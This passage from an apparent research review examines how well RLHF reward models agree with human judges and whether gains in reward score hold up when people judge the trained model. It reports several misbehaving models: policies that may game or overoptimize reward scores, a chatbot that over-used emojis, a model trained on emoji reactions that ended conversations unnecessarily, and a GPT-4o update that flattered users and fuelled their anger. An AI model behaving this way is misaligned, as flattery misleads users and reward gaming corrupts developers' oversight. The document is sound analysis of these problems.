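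In the extreme case, annotators split evenly on 54% of pairs and agree unanimously on the rest. Any two annotators then agree on all of the 46% and, on average, half of the 54%, or 73% of pairs overall. A perfect predictor would also match an annotator's choice 73% of the time, for the same reason. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs that produces 73% agreement puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. For example, if half the pairs split 97 to 3 and the other half split 60 to 40, the ceiling is about 78.5%.

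The voting results give a rough idea of where in that range the ceiling lies. If all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs, a vote of three labelers would predict a fourth labeler's choice no better than one labeler does. If errors were equally likely on every pair, agreement would rise from 68.6% between individuals to about 74% with a vote of three, and it actually rose to 74.4%. On three other sets of summaries, voting raised agreement by 2, 6 and 8 points, compared with the rises of about 6, 4 and 6 points, respectively, expected if errors were equally likely on every pair.

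These figures are noisy, with standard errors of 2 to 8 points, and some of the panels may have had more than three members. Together, though, they suggest that the ceiling for these summaries was near the top of its range, at about 80%, which would put the reward model's 71% well below it. The model's accuracy was probably still improving, since each doubling of the training data added about 1.1 points and each doubling of model size added about 1.8.

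A predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, but the labelers' majority vote agreed with a researcher 84% of the time. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons because it preferred to have more comparisons.

The ceiling calculation also assumes that annotators' errors are independent. If annotators share a bias, such as favouring copied sentences, they will agree more often and the calculated ceiling will rise, although the labels are no better. A model that knew who was judging could also exceed a ceiling calculated for annotators in general, because lasting differences in taste would help it predict that person's choices.

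The ceiling set by human agreement also depends on how carefully people judge. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing the comparisons with each other. Many of the disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out, though people also defer to one another in discussion.

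A reward model can be well calibrated without reaching the ceiling set by disagreement among people. It may predict a 60% preference because people split 60 to 40, or because it can't identify the answer that nearly everyone would prefer. In the second case, it will be right on 60% of such pairs, as calibration requires, but a better model would be right on almost all of them.

### Clear differences and near-ties

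Meta's Llama 2 results show how much a reward model's accuracy depends on which pairs of responses it is tested on. Meta reported the accuracy of its two reward models separately for each of the four levels of preference strength that annotators could choose.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Safety reward model on safety pairs | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
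| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The safety model's accuracy depends on how many of the test pairs are clear-cut, so a critic could correctly cite 64.5% and a defender 94.3%. If 80% of the pairs were of the clearest kind and the rest were near-ties, the model would score 87%. If 20% were of the clearest kind and 80% were near-ties, it would score 63%.

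The reward model's 55.3% on near-ties may reflect inconsistent human choices rather than a flaw in the model. Annotators who say they are unsure might well choose differently the next day, and no model can predict a random choice. Meta's team says that people also agree with each other more often when the answers clearly differ, but gives no rates for each level of difference. Without those rates, it is unclear whether the reward model does worse than a person on close pairs.

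The 94.3% is probably somewhat too high, because Meta had excluded pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and the model would have got many of those wrong. Meta's team argues that pairs in which one answer is clearly better matter most for improving the chat model. That is reasonable early in training, but once the chat model rarely gives unsafe answers, most of the pairs it produces are harder to rank.

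Meta also had three annotators rate each answer on its own, using a seven-point scale, and found that the reward scores followed these ratings well. This is compatible with accuracy of about 64% on pairs, because a model that has trouble ranking two answers of similar quality can still easily put answers in rough order when they range from terrible to excellent.

### Safety compared with helpfulness

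The evidence does not show that people agree more about safety than about helpfulness when they rank answers. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed slightly less often about which answer was more harmful than about which was more helpful. Their reward models were also less accurate on harmlessness than on helpfulness, both in the first round of training and when trained on data from all three rounds (70.4% for harmlessness, 74.0% for helpfulness).

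Agreement looks much better when people label single answers. Meta measured it with AC2, a version of the AC1 statistic for graded ratings. Its raters averaged 0.92 on the safety of Llama 2's answers, compared with 0.37 to 0.55 on helpfulness. But one of the Llama 2 models broke the safety rules in only about 4% of its answers, and at that rate a high value is easy to reach. Two raters who each flagged a random 4% of answers would agree on 92.3% of them. AC1 for yes-or-no labels puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 7.7%, so these raters would score

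(0.923 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) = 0.92

AC2 on a five-point scale is calculated differently, since it gives partial credit for near misses. Even so, Meta's 0.92 is little evidence that its raters recognised the same unsafe answers. The more informative values come from batches by models whose answers broke the rules more often, where AC2 was lower, down to 0.70.

Agreement also depends on the kind of pair. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB*, a reward model benchmark with more than 18,000 pairs, and used GPT-4 to decide which answer in each pair was better. Three people then judged a random sample of 200 pairs from RMB and RewardBench. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed as follows.

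| Benchmark | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RMB | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| RewardBench | 74.8% | 89.1% |

Most of RewardBench's harmlessness pairs contain a refusal and a harmful answer. RMB also includes pairs in which both answers are harmless and one handles the request better, and there the advantage of safety over helpfulness nearly disappears. The sample is so small that the difference between 75.4% and 78.0% means little, but the larger difference between the two harmlessness figures is more likely to be real.

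Of the eight conventional reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested on RMB, six were less accurate on harmlessness pairs than on helpfulness pairs. One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, was right on 82% of helpfulness pairs and 69% of harmlessness pairs. Starling-RM-34B was the most accurate on harmlessness, at 80%.

These percentages measure agreement with GPT-4, so they are weaker evidence of agreement with people than they seem. If a reward model matches GPT-4 on 80% of pairs, GPT-4 matches people on 78%, and their errors are independent, the reward model will match people on only 67%. Its agreement with people could be lower if it makes many of the same mistakes as GPT-4, or much higher if it is often right where GPT-4 is wrong.

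A reward model trained for helpfulness can do worse than chance on safety. When Meta tested SteamSHP, an open reward model, on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, it was right only 34% of the time, so it scored the more harmful answer higher in about two pairs out of three. Presumably its training had taught it to favour answers that do what the user asks. Meta's own helpfulness model did much better on Meta's safety pairs, at 62.8% overall and 89.9% on the clearest, close to the dedicated safety model. But it had also been trained on some of Meta's safety comparisons.

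Accuracy on safety labels also depends on how hard people try to provoke the policy. In Dai and colleagues' first round, the cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or harmful. From the second round, researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, and accuracy fell to 85%. The lower figure is the better guide for developers because attackers keep looking for such prompts.

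### Recent figures from LM Arena

LM Arena is a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. *DualEval* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compared users' votes with the scores of two reward models. One was a public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The other was LM Arena's own 32-billion-parameter model, whose training data included more than five million human comparisons.

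| Subject | Pairs | Public reward model | LM Arena's reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Over all 891 pairs, the public model was right 62% of the time and LM Arena's model 75% of the time. The samples are small, so the public model's figures could each be off by 5 to 8 points. The test left out ties, which makes both models look better than they would in ordinary use. It also did not cover safety.

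The test has no figure for how often two users would agree, but LM Arena's reward model gives some indication of how predictable their votes are. It predicted 74% of votes on everyday requests, so the highest accuracy possible on those requests must be about 74% or more. Inconsistent voting therefore cannot explain why the public model predicted only 60%. LM Arena's model had an advantage because it was presumably trained largely on data from the same site, and so had learned what those users like. A developer who applies a public reward model to its own users should expect results closer to the public model's.

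A small difference in reward models' pairwise accuracy can mean a large difference in how well they rank language models. Li and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 18 recent language models and compared the rankings with the site's public leaderboards, which are based on users' votes. On the other expert subjects, the two reward models were only 6 points apart in pairwise accuracy, but the rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.87 for LM Arena's model and 0.25 for the public one. Random errors would largely have averaged out over 300 prompts, so the public model probably rewarded features of some language models' answers that users did not value.

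### A test that would settle the matter

None of these projects measured everything needed on one set of safety pairs. A developer could do so by having ten people judge each of 1,000 fresh pairs from its current policy. These people should come from the same pool as the reward model's annotators but should not have supplied any of its training data. For each pair, the developer would set one person aside, take the majority choice of the other nine, and check whether that person and the reward model each match it. Repeating this for each of the ten people would give human and model agreement rates on the same task.

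Ten judgements per pair would also show which pairs people split on, so the ceiling on agreement would no longer depend on an assumption about errors. Annotators should be able to say that both answers are bad. They should also judge some pairs again a week later, to separate lasting disagreement from carelessness. The developer should report results separately for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, two safe answers, and two unsafe answers, because changing the mix could make an overall average look good or bad.

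*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the price of a comparison at 10 to 70 cents, so the 10,000 judgements would cost $1,000 to $7,000, perhaps more for hostile prompts. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which is 140 times as many.

The developer should also check what kinds of answers the reward model wrongly favors, for instance whether it prefers longer answers or unnecessary refusals more often than the nine people do. Running the same test on answers from early and late in training would show whether the reward model still agrees with people as the policy changes. If the reward model's agreement with the nine falls sharply while the tenth person's does not, the policy has started producing answers that the reward model can't judge reliably, even though people still can.

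## Do gains measured by a reward model appear when people judge the trained model?

A reward model can agree closely with annotators on individual pairs of responses and still mismeasure what training achieved, because the policy also learns from the reward model's mistakes. Defenders of reward models expect a policy that scores as safer to look safer to people too, while critics expect some or all of the gain to disappear. Testing this requires people to judge a policy both before and after training. Few developers have published such a comparison for safety, and the most detailed one dates from 2023.

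### The human check on MART

Ge and colleagues used scores from Llama 2's safety and helpfulness reward models to choose MART's training answers, and used the same reward models to measure the result. They recognised that the model might have learned to score well on the reward models instead of becoming safer, so they also had annotators flag harmful answers. Both checks covered five systems and two sets of hostile prompts, 752 from Meta's own SafeEval and 2,312 from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In the reward-model check, an answer counted as a violation if its safety score was below 0.5.

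| System | SafeEval, by people | SafeEval, by score | Anthropic prompts, by people | Anthropic prompts, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.2% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 26.7% |
| After MART | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| ChatGPT | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 chat model (70B) | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The score and the annotators rank the five systems in the same order on both sets, which Ge and colleagues take as strong alignment between the two. That holds for large differences, such as the gap between the starting model and the others, but the three safest systems are so close that their order means little. On SafeEval, a single answer separates ChatGPT from GPT-4, since 5.7% and 5.6% of 752 prompts are 43 and 42 answers.

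The reward model's scores and the human annotators both show that MART reduced violations, but they disagree about how much. On SafeEval, the scores showed a drop of about 85%, from 236 violating answers to 36, while annotators found a drop of about 54%, from 129 to 60. The results were closer on the Anthropic prompts, where violations fell by 74% according to the scores and 60% according to annotators. A developer who relied on the scores alone would have underestimated how many violations remained on SafeEval.

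### A gamed score or a misleading cut-off

If MART's policy had learned to write answers that score well but that people still find harmful, the score should underestimate its violations more than it underestimates other systems'. On SafeEval, people found 1.7 times as many violations in MART's answers as the score indicated, and about twice as many for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI presumably never trained against Meta's reward models. On the Anthropic prompts, the score overestimated MART's violation rate, at 6.9% against 4.9% in human judgments. Gaming the score is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

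The cut-off explains more. Suppose people flag a fixed share of the answers that score below 0.5 and a smaller fixed share of those that score above it. Fitting this to the three systems that had not trained against the score (the starting model, ChatGPT and GPT-4) gives

SafeEval: human rate = 4.5% + 0.40 × score rate

Anthropic prompts: human rate = 1.3% + 0.41 × score rate

On SafeEval, people flagged about 45% of the answers below the cut-off and 4.5% of those above it. A model with many low-scoring answers therefore looks worse by score than it does to people, and a model with few looks better. The share of answers below the cut-off equals the share people flag at about 8% on SafeEval and 2% on the Anthropic prompts. MART's policy is below 8% on SafeEval and above 2% on the Anthropic prompts, so the score undercounts its violations on SafeEval and overcounts them on the Anthropic prompts.

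The same formulas predict what people would have found for MART if its policy had not gamed the score at all. On SafeEval they predict 6.5%, a 62% cut from the starting model, so most of the gap between 85% and 54% comes from where the cut-off falls. People actually found 8.0% on SafeEval, and 4.9% on the Anthropic prompts, where the formulas predict 4.1%. Both differences are in the direction gaming would produce, but each is less than two standard errors. Llama 2's chat model, which did train against these reward models, shows no such excess on either set.

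This calculation assumes a straight-line relation, but only one of the three fitted systems has a high violation rate, so the data don't show whether the relation is straight in between, where MART lies. Ge and colleagues also had people judge the policy only before training and after the fourth round. By the reward model's score, 60% of the improvement on SafeEval came in the first round, when violations fell to 15.4%. Without human judgments after each round, we can't tell whether the later rounds helped as much as the score suggests. The human check also covered only safety, so it can't rule out that the policy became less useful.

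People and the score can also flag the same number of answers but disagree about which ones. On SafeEval, people flagged 60 MART answers and the score flagged only 36, so it missed at least 24 of the answers that people flagged. Such disagreement matters a great deal to a developer who uses the score to screen answers before users see them, though little to one comparing two models.

People have also confirmed that models became safer in other projects. Crowdworkers found far fewer harmful answers after Safe RLHF, and outside reviewers rated safe-completions modestly safer than refusal training. Neither project published a reward model's estimate of the same gain alongside the human one, so MART's table is still useful despite its age.

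### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The best recent evidence concerns engagement, not safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model trained on those choices guided each update.

Before the public launch in July 2024, people compared each new version with the previous one in live conversations. They preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's estimates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. Its smallest estimated gain over an even split (3.6 points) was larger than the largest gain people found (2.5 points).

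Some of that gap may come from how developers count wins. Suppose people would prefer the new version's reply 52% of the time on every prompt. A perfect reward model would score that reply slightly higher every time, giving the new version a 100% win rate. Averaging the model's predicted probabilities would give the correct 52%. Counting wins applies a cut-off, and like MART's cut-off, it can exaggerate a small but real improvement. Random errors pull the win rate towards 50%, so they cannot explain the inflated figures. The human and automatic tests also used different conversations, which may explain part of the gap.

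After the launch, Meta ran A/B tests on eight more versions, giving each new model to randomly chosen users for a week while others kept the old one. Nie and colleagues measured how many users engaged (breadth) and how much those users engaged (depth). Seven of the eight versions improved on the model they replaced. Version 14 increased breadth the most, by 8.8%.

Version 12 was the exception. On user conversations, the reward model preferred it to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest rate for any version, but engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from Meta's internal testers, it won only 43.7% of the time, a warning the team could have acted on before release. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign of overoptimization and aims for about 60%. Later versions stayed under that limit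 and engagement rose again, though one failure is weak evidence for any particular limit.

Moderate gains in the reward model's score mostly coincided with higher user engagement, but the largest gain did not. Engagement is a poor proxy for people's considered judgement of an answer, let alone for safety, because people may keep talking to a chatbot that flatters or upsets them.

The project also measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. A model trained on data up to September 2024 got 72.5% of comparisons right on that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% on the next three. On live conversations, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50% or 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Retraining on each new batch restored most of the accuracy. The moderate gains therefore come from a team that kept replacing its reward model, and a developer who trained against the first reward model for a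 year should not expect the same gains.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a smaller test on general answers, in which people and four AI judges blindly compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with its starting model. By majority vote, the AI judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the starting model in 13.3%. People preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, both groups favoured the trained policy more than 80% of the time. The main difference was that people called ties more often. The test was small and the annotators were not experts, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such gains are illusory.

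### Whether accuracy predicts the result

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more accurate reward models produce larger gains in human votes. The team sampled 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 8,000 prompts. They used each of nine reward models to rank the answers, then paired the top answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization, and entered the nine copies on LM Arena (then called Chatbot Arena) for users' blind votes.

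| Reward model used in training | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 |
| *None (Llama 3.1 8B as released)* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 |

Five of the nine reward models improved the language model and four left it slightly below where it started, though those four differences are within the margin of error. Even the best improvement, 38 points, corresponds to winning only about 55% of the time against the original. All nine were popular, highly rated reward models. Size was no guide, since the largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last. (Four of the researchers had also worked on the Athene models, but the blind voting limits how much that could matter.)

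Frick and colleagues then checked which offline tests would have predicted these ratings. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on about 16,000 earlier votes from the same site, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts predicted the ratings slightly better than its average score did, which fits the idea that a policy exploits the areas where its reward model is least accurate. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots had almost no relation to the ratings. The researchers suggest this is because the policy learns from single pairs, and ranking whole systems averages away the errors on those pairs.

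With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 could plausibly reflect a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, and the one that correlated best will tend to look better than it is. The experiment supports choosing a reward model by its accuracy on votes from the people it is meant to represent, but only for ordinary helpfulness, not safety, because the researchers removed potentially harmful conversations from the data.

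### RewardBench and its successor

A reward model's accuracy on other tests may not predict how people judge the model trained with it. RewardBench, the benchmark developers have used most, has nearly 3,000 pairs on chat, reasoning and safety, many taken from existing tests. Among these nine strong reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena rating for the trained model.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder replacement for RewardBench, mostly from unpublished prompts written by real users. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The safety section is an exception, with leading models getting 88% to 97% of it right, compared with 35% to 66% of the questions on following precise instructions. Its 450 prompts cover both what a model should refuse and what it should answer. Malik and colleagues deliberately left out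 safety cases on which users might disagree, so the scores can't show whether a reward model handles borderline requests well.

Scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The tests covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following, but not safety, and they used no human votes. The correlation shows that a benchmark can predict how well a reward model picks from a fixed set of answers, which is close to what the benchmark measures.

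The link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance was much weaker with reinforcement learning, in a test that trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and both middling and high-scoring reward models could raise that to about 60. Above a modest level, greater reward model accuracy produced no measurable further gain.

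Results dropped sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or if the reward model's training prompts differed in kind from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a leading reward model's training recipe with their own base model and prompts, rather than download that reward model.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

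*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a reward model's accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If every answer the policy is likely to write gets nearly the same score, the policy receives almost no training signal.

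They measure this by the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers:

variance = average of (score − policy's average score)²

Suppose the policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance is 0.167 for the first and 0.00167 for the second. The paper proves that the time needed to reach a given improvement is at least proportional to 1 / variance^(1/3), so this minimum time is about 4.6 times as long with the second model. Putting all reward models on a common scale does not remove the problem, because the second model's widest score gaps may be between answers that the policy almost never writes.

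The team tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a large reward model's scores as the "true" quality of each answer. They trained smaller reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a flat reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Variance |
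|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on other models' answers only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True scores, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| True scores | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The flat reward model made no ranking errors, yet true quality rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. In the first two passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised true quality more than training directly on the true scores. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94.

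Those correlations come from only six reward models, one of which combines perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy would probably not hold in general. The less accurate reward models also had only a temporary advantage, because with longer training the true quality of the models trained on them levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Razin and colleagues conclude that a developer needs both accuracy, which protects against overoptimization, and variance, which sets the speed of learning.

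In a second experiment, they trained several policies against four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from one policy to the next. The least accurate of the four produced the highest variance and the largest rise in its own score, so a developer watching only the score would have picked it, but true quality did not rise as much.

Accuracy may have done so well in Frick and colleagues' test because of how the models were trained. Direct preference optimization uses the reward model only to decide which of two answers is better, not by how much. The answers also all came from the starting model, so the reward models never had to judge the kind of text that a long training run produces.

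Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, kept the first condition and dropped the second. They used AI judges that picked the better of two stories, and the policy wrote new pairs throughout training. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy reached a higher peak rating when trained with judges that answered directly. In a separate test, a judge saved after 250 of its 300 training steps produced a better policy than the final version did, although it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

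A larger AI model rated those stories, and no person did. Like the judges that won, it answered directly, so it may share their preferences. When a different AI model compared the best stories from policies trained with each kind of judge, the direct judges' policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no evidence of a difference. Such ratings can also be misleading because a judge that sees one pair at a time can't notice repetition across many stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the winning policy at its peak began with the same line, which a person would notice after reading ten of them.

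### When users' approval is the reward

Developers can also train a reward model directly on signs of human approval, which should close the gap between its score and human judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a "love" emoji, then gave its score a moderate or a heavy weight in training the chatbot. The gains in score did appear among users. In an A/B test, love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the heavy one. But the model trained with the heavy weight had also started ending conversations unnecessarily.

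Meta's experience with its characters suggests why. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes. A reward model trained on those reactions learns to score flattery and farewells highly. The team decided not to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model shaped partly by this kind of signal, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version, fully rolled out on 25 April, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Within two days it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing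 instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the flattery worse. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward.

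Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behaviour had good results, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI released the model based on the test results, despite the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when A/B tests look good.

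Users' immediate preferences were part of the problem in this episode, although it is often cited as a case of a reward score drifting away from human preference. People in the A/B test liked the model, while the testers who had doubts were experienced designers who knew OpenAI's published rules and had talked to it at length. So when a developer reports that people confirmed a gain, it matters whether those people were reacting to one pleasant reply or judging the model's conduct against a standard.

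### An experiment for safety scores

MART's table does not show whether its policy raised its score slightly by exploiting flaws in the reward model, because people judged only two stages of training and there was no suitable policy to compare it with. A developer could fix both problems by training two policies from the same starting model, one against the safety reward model under test and the other against a second reward model built on a different base model and fitted to other annotators' labels.

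The developer would save each policy at six points in training and collect its answers to the same 2,000 hostile prompts each time. The reward model would score all the answers, and three people who had labelled none of the training data would mark each one as safe or harmful. The developer would mainly compare snapshots of the two policies that have the same violation rate according to the reward model. If people flag more answers from the first policy, it has learned to exploit the reward model. If they flag the two equally, any remaining gap between the score and the human figures comes from the cut-off or some other general fault in the score.

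Including the starting model, this requires 78,000 judgements. At 10 to 70 cents each, the range given earlier for a comparison, they would cost $7,800 to $54,600. Two thousand answers per snapshot are usually enough to distinguish a 5% violation rate from 7%, but not from 6%. Having three people judge each answer is worth the expense. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model on single labels, training seemed to raise its accuracy by only about one point, from 59.0% to 60.2%, but the same training raised it by four points on pairs where three annotators agreed.

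The developer should add harmless prompts that look dangerous, since a policy that refuses everything would otherwise win. Some reviewers should also hold long conversations with the final models and judge them against written rules, because the GPT-4o update passed tests based on quick reactions. Repeating the experiment with reward models of different accuracy would show whether better agreement on pairs produces safer policies. That would multiply the cost, but Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models this way, using 12,190 votes from volunteers.
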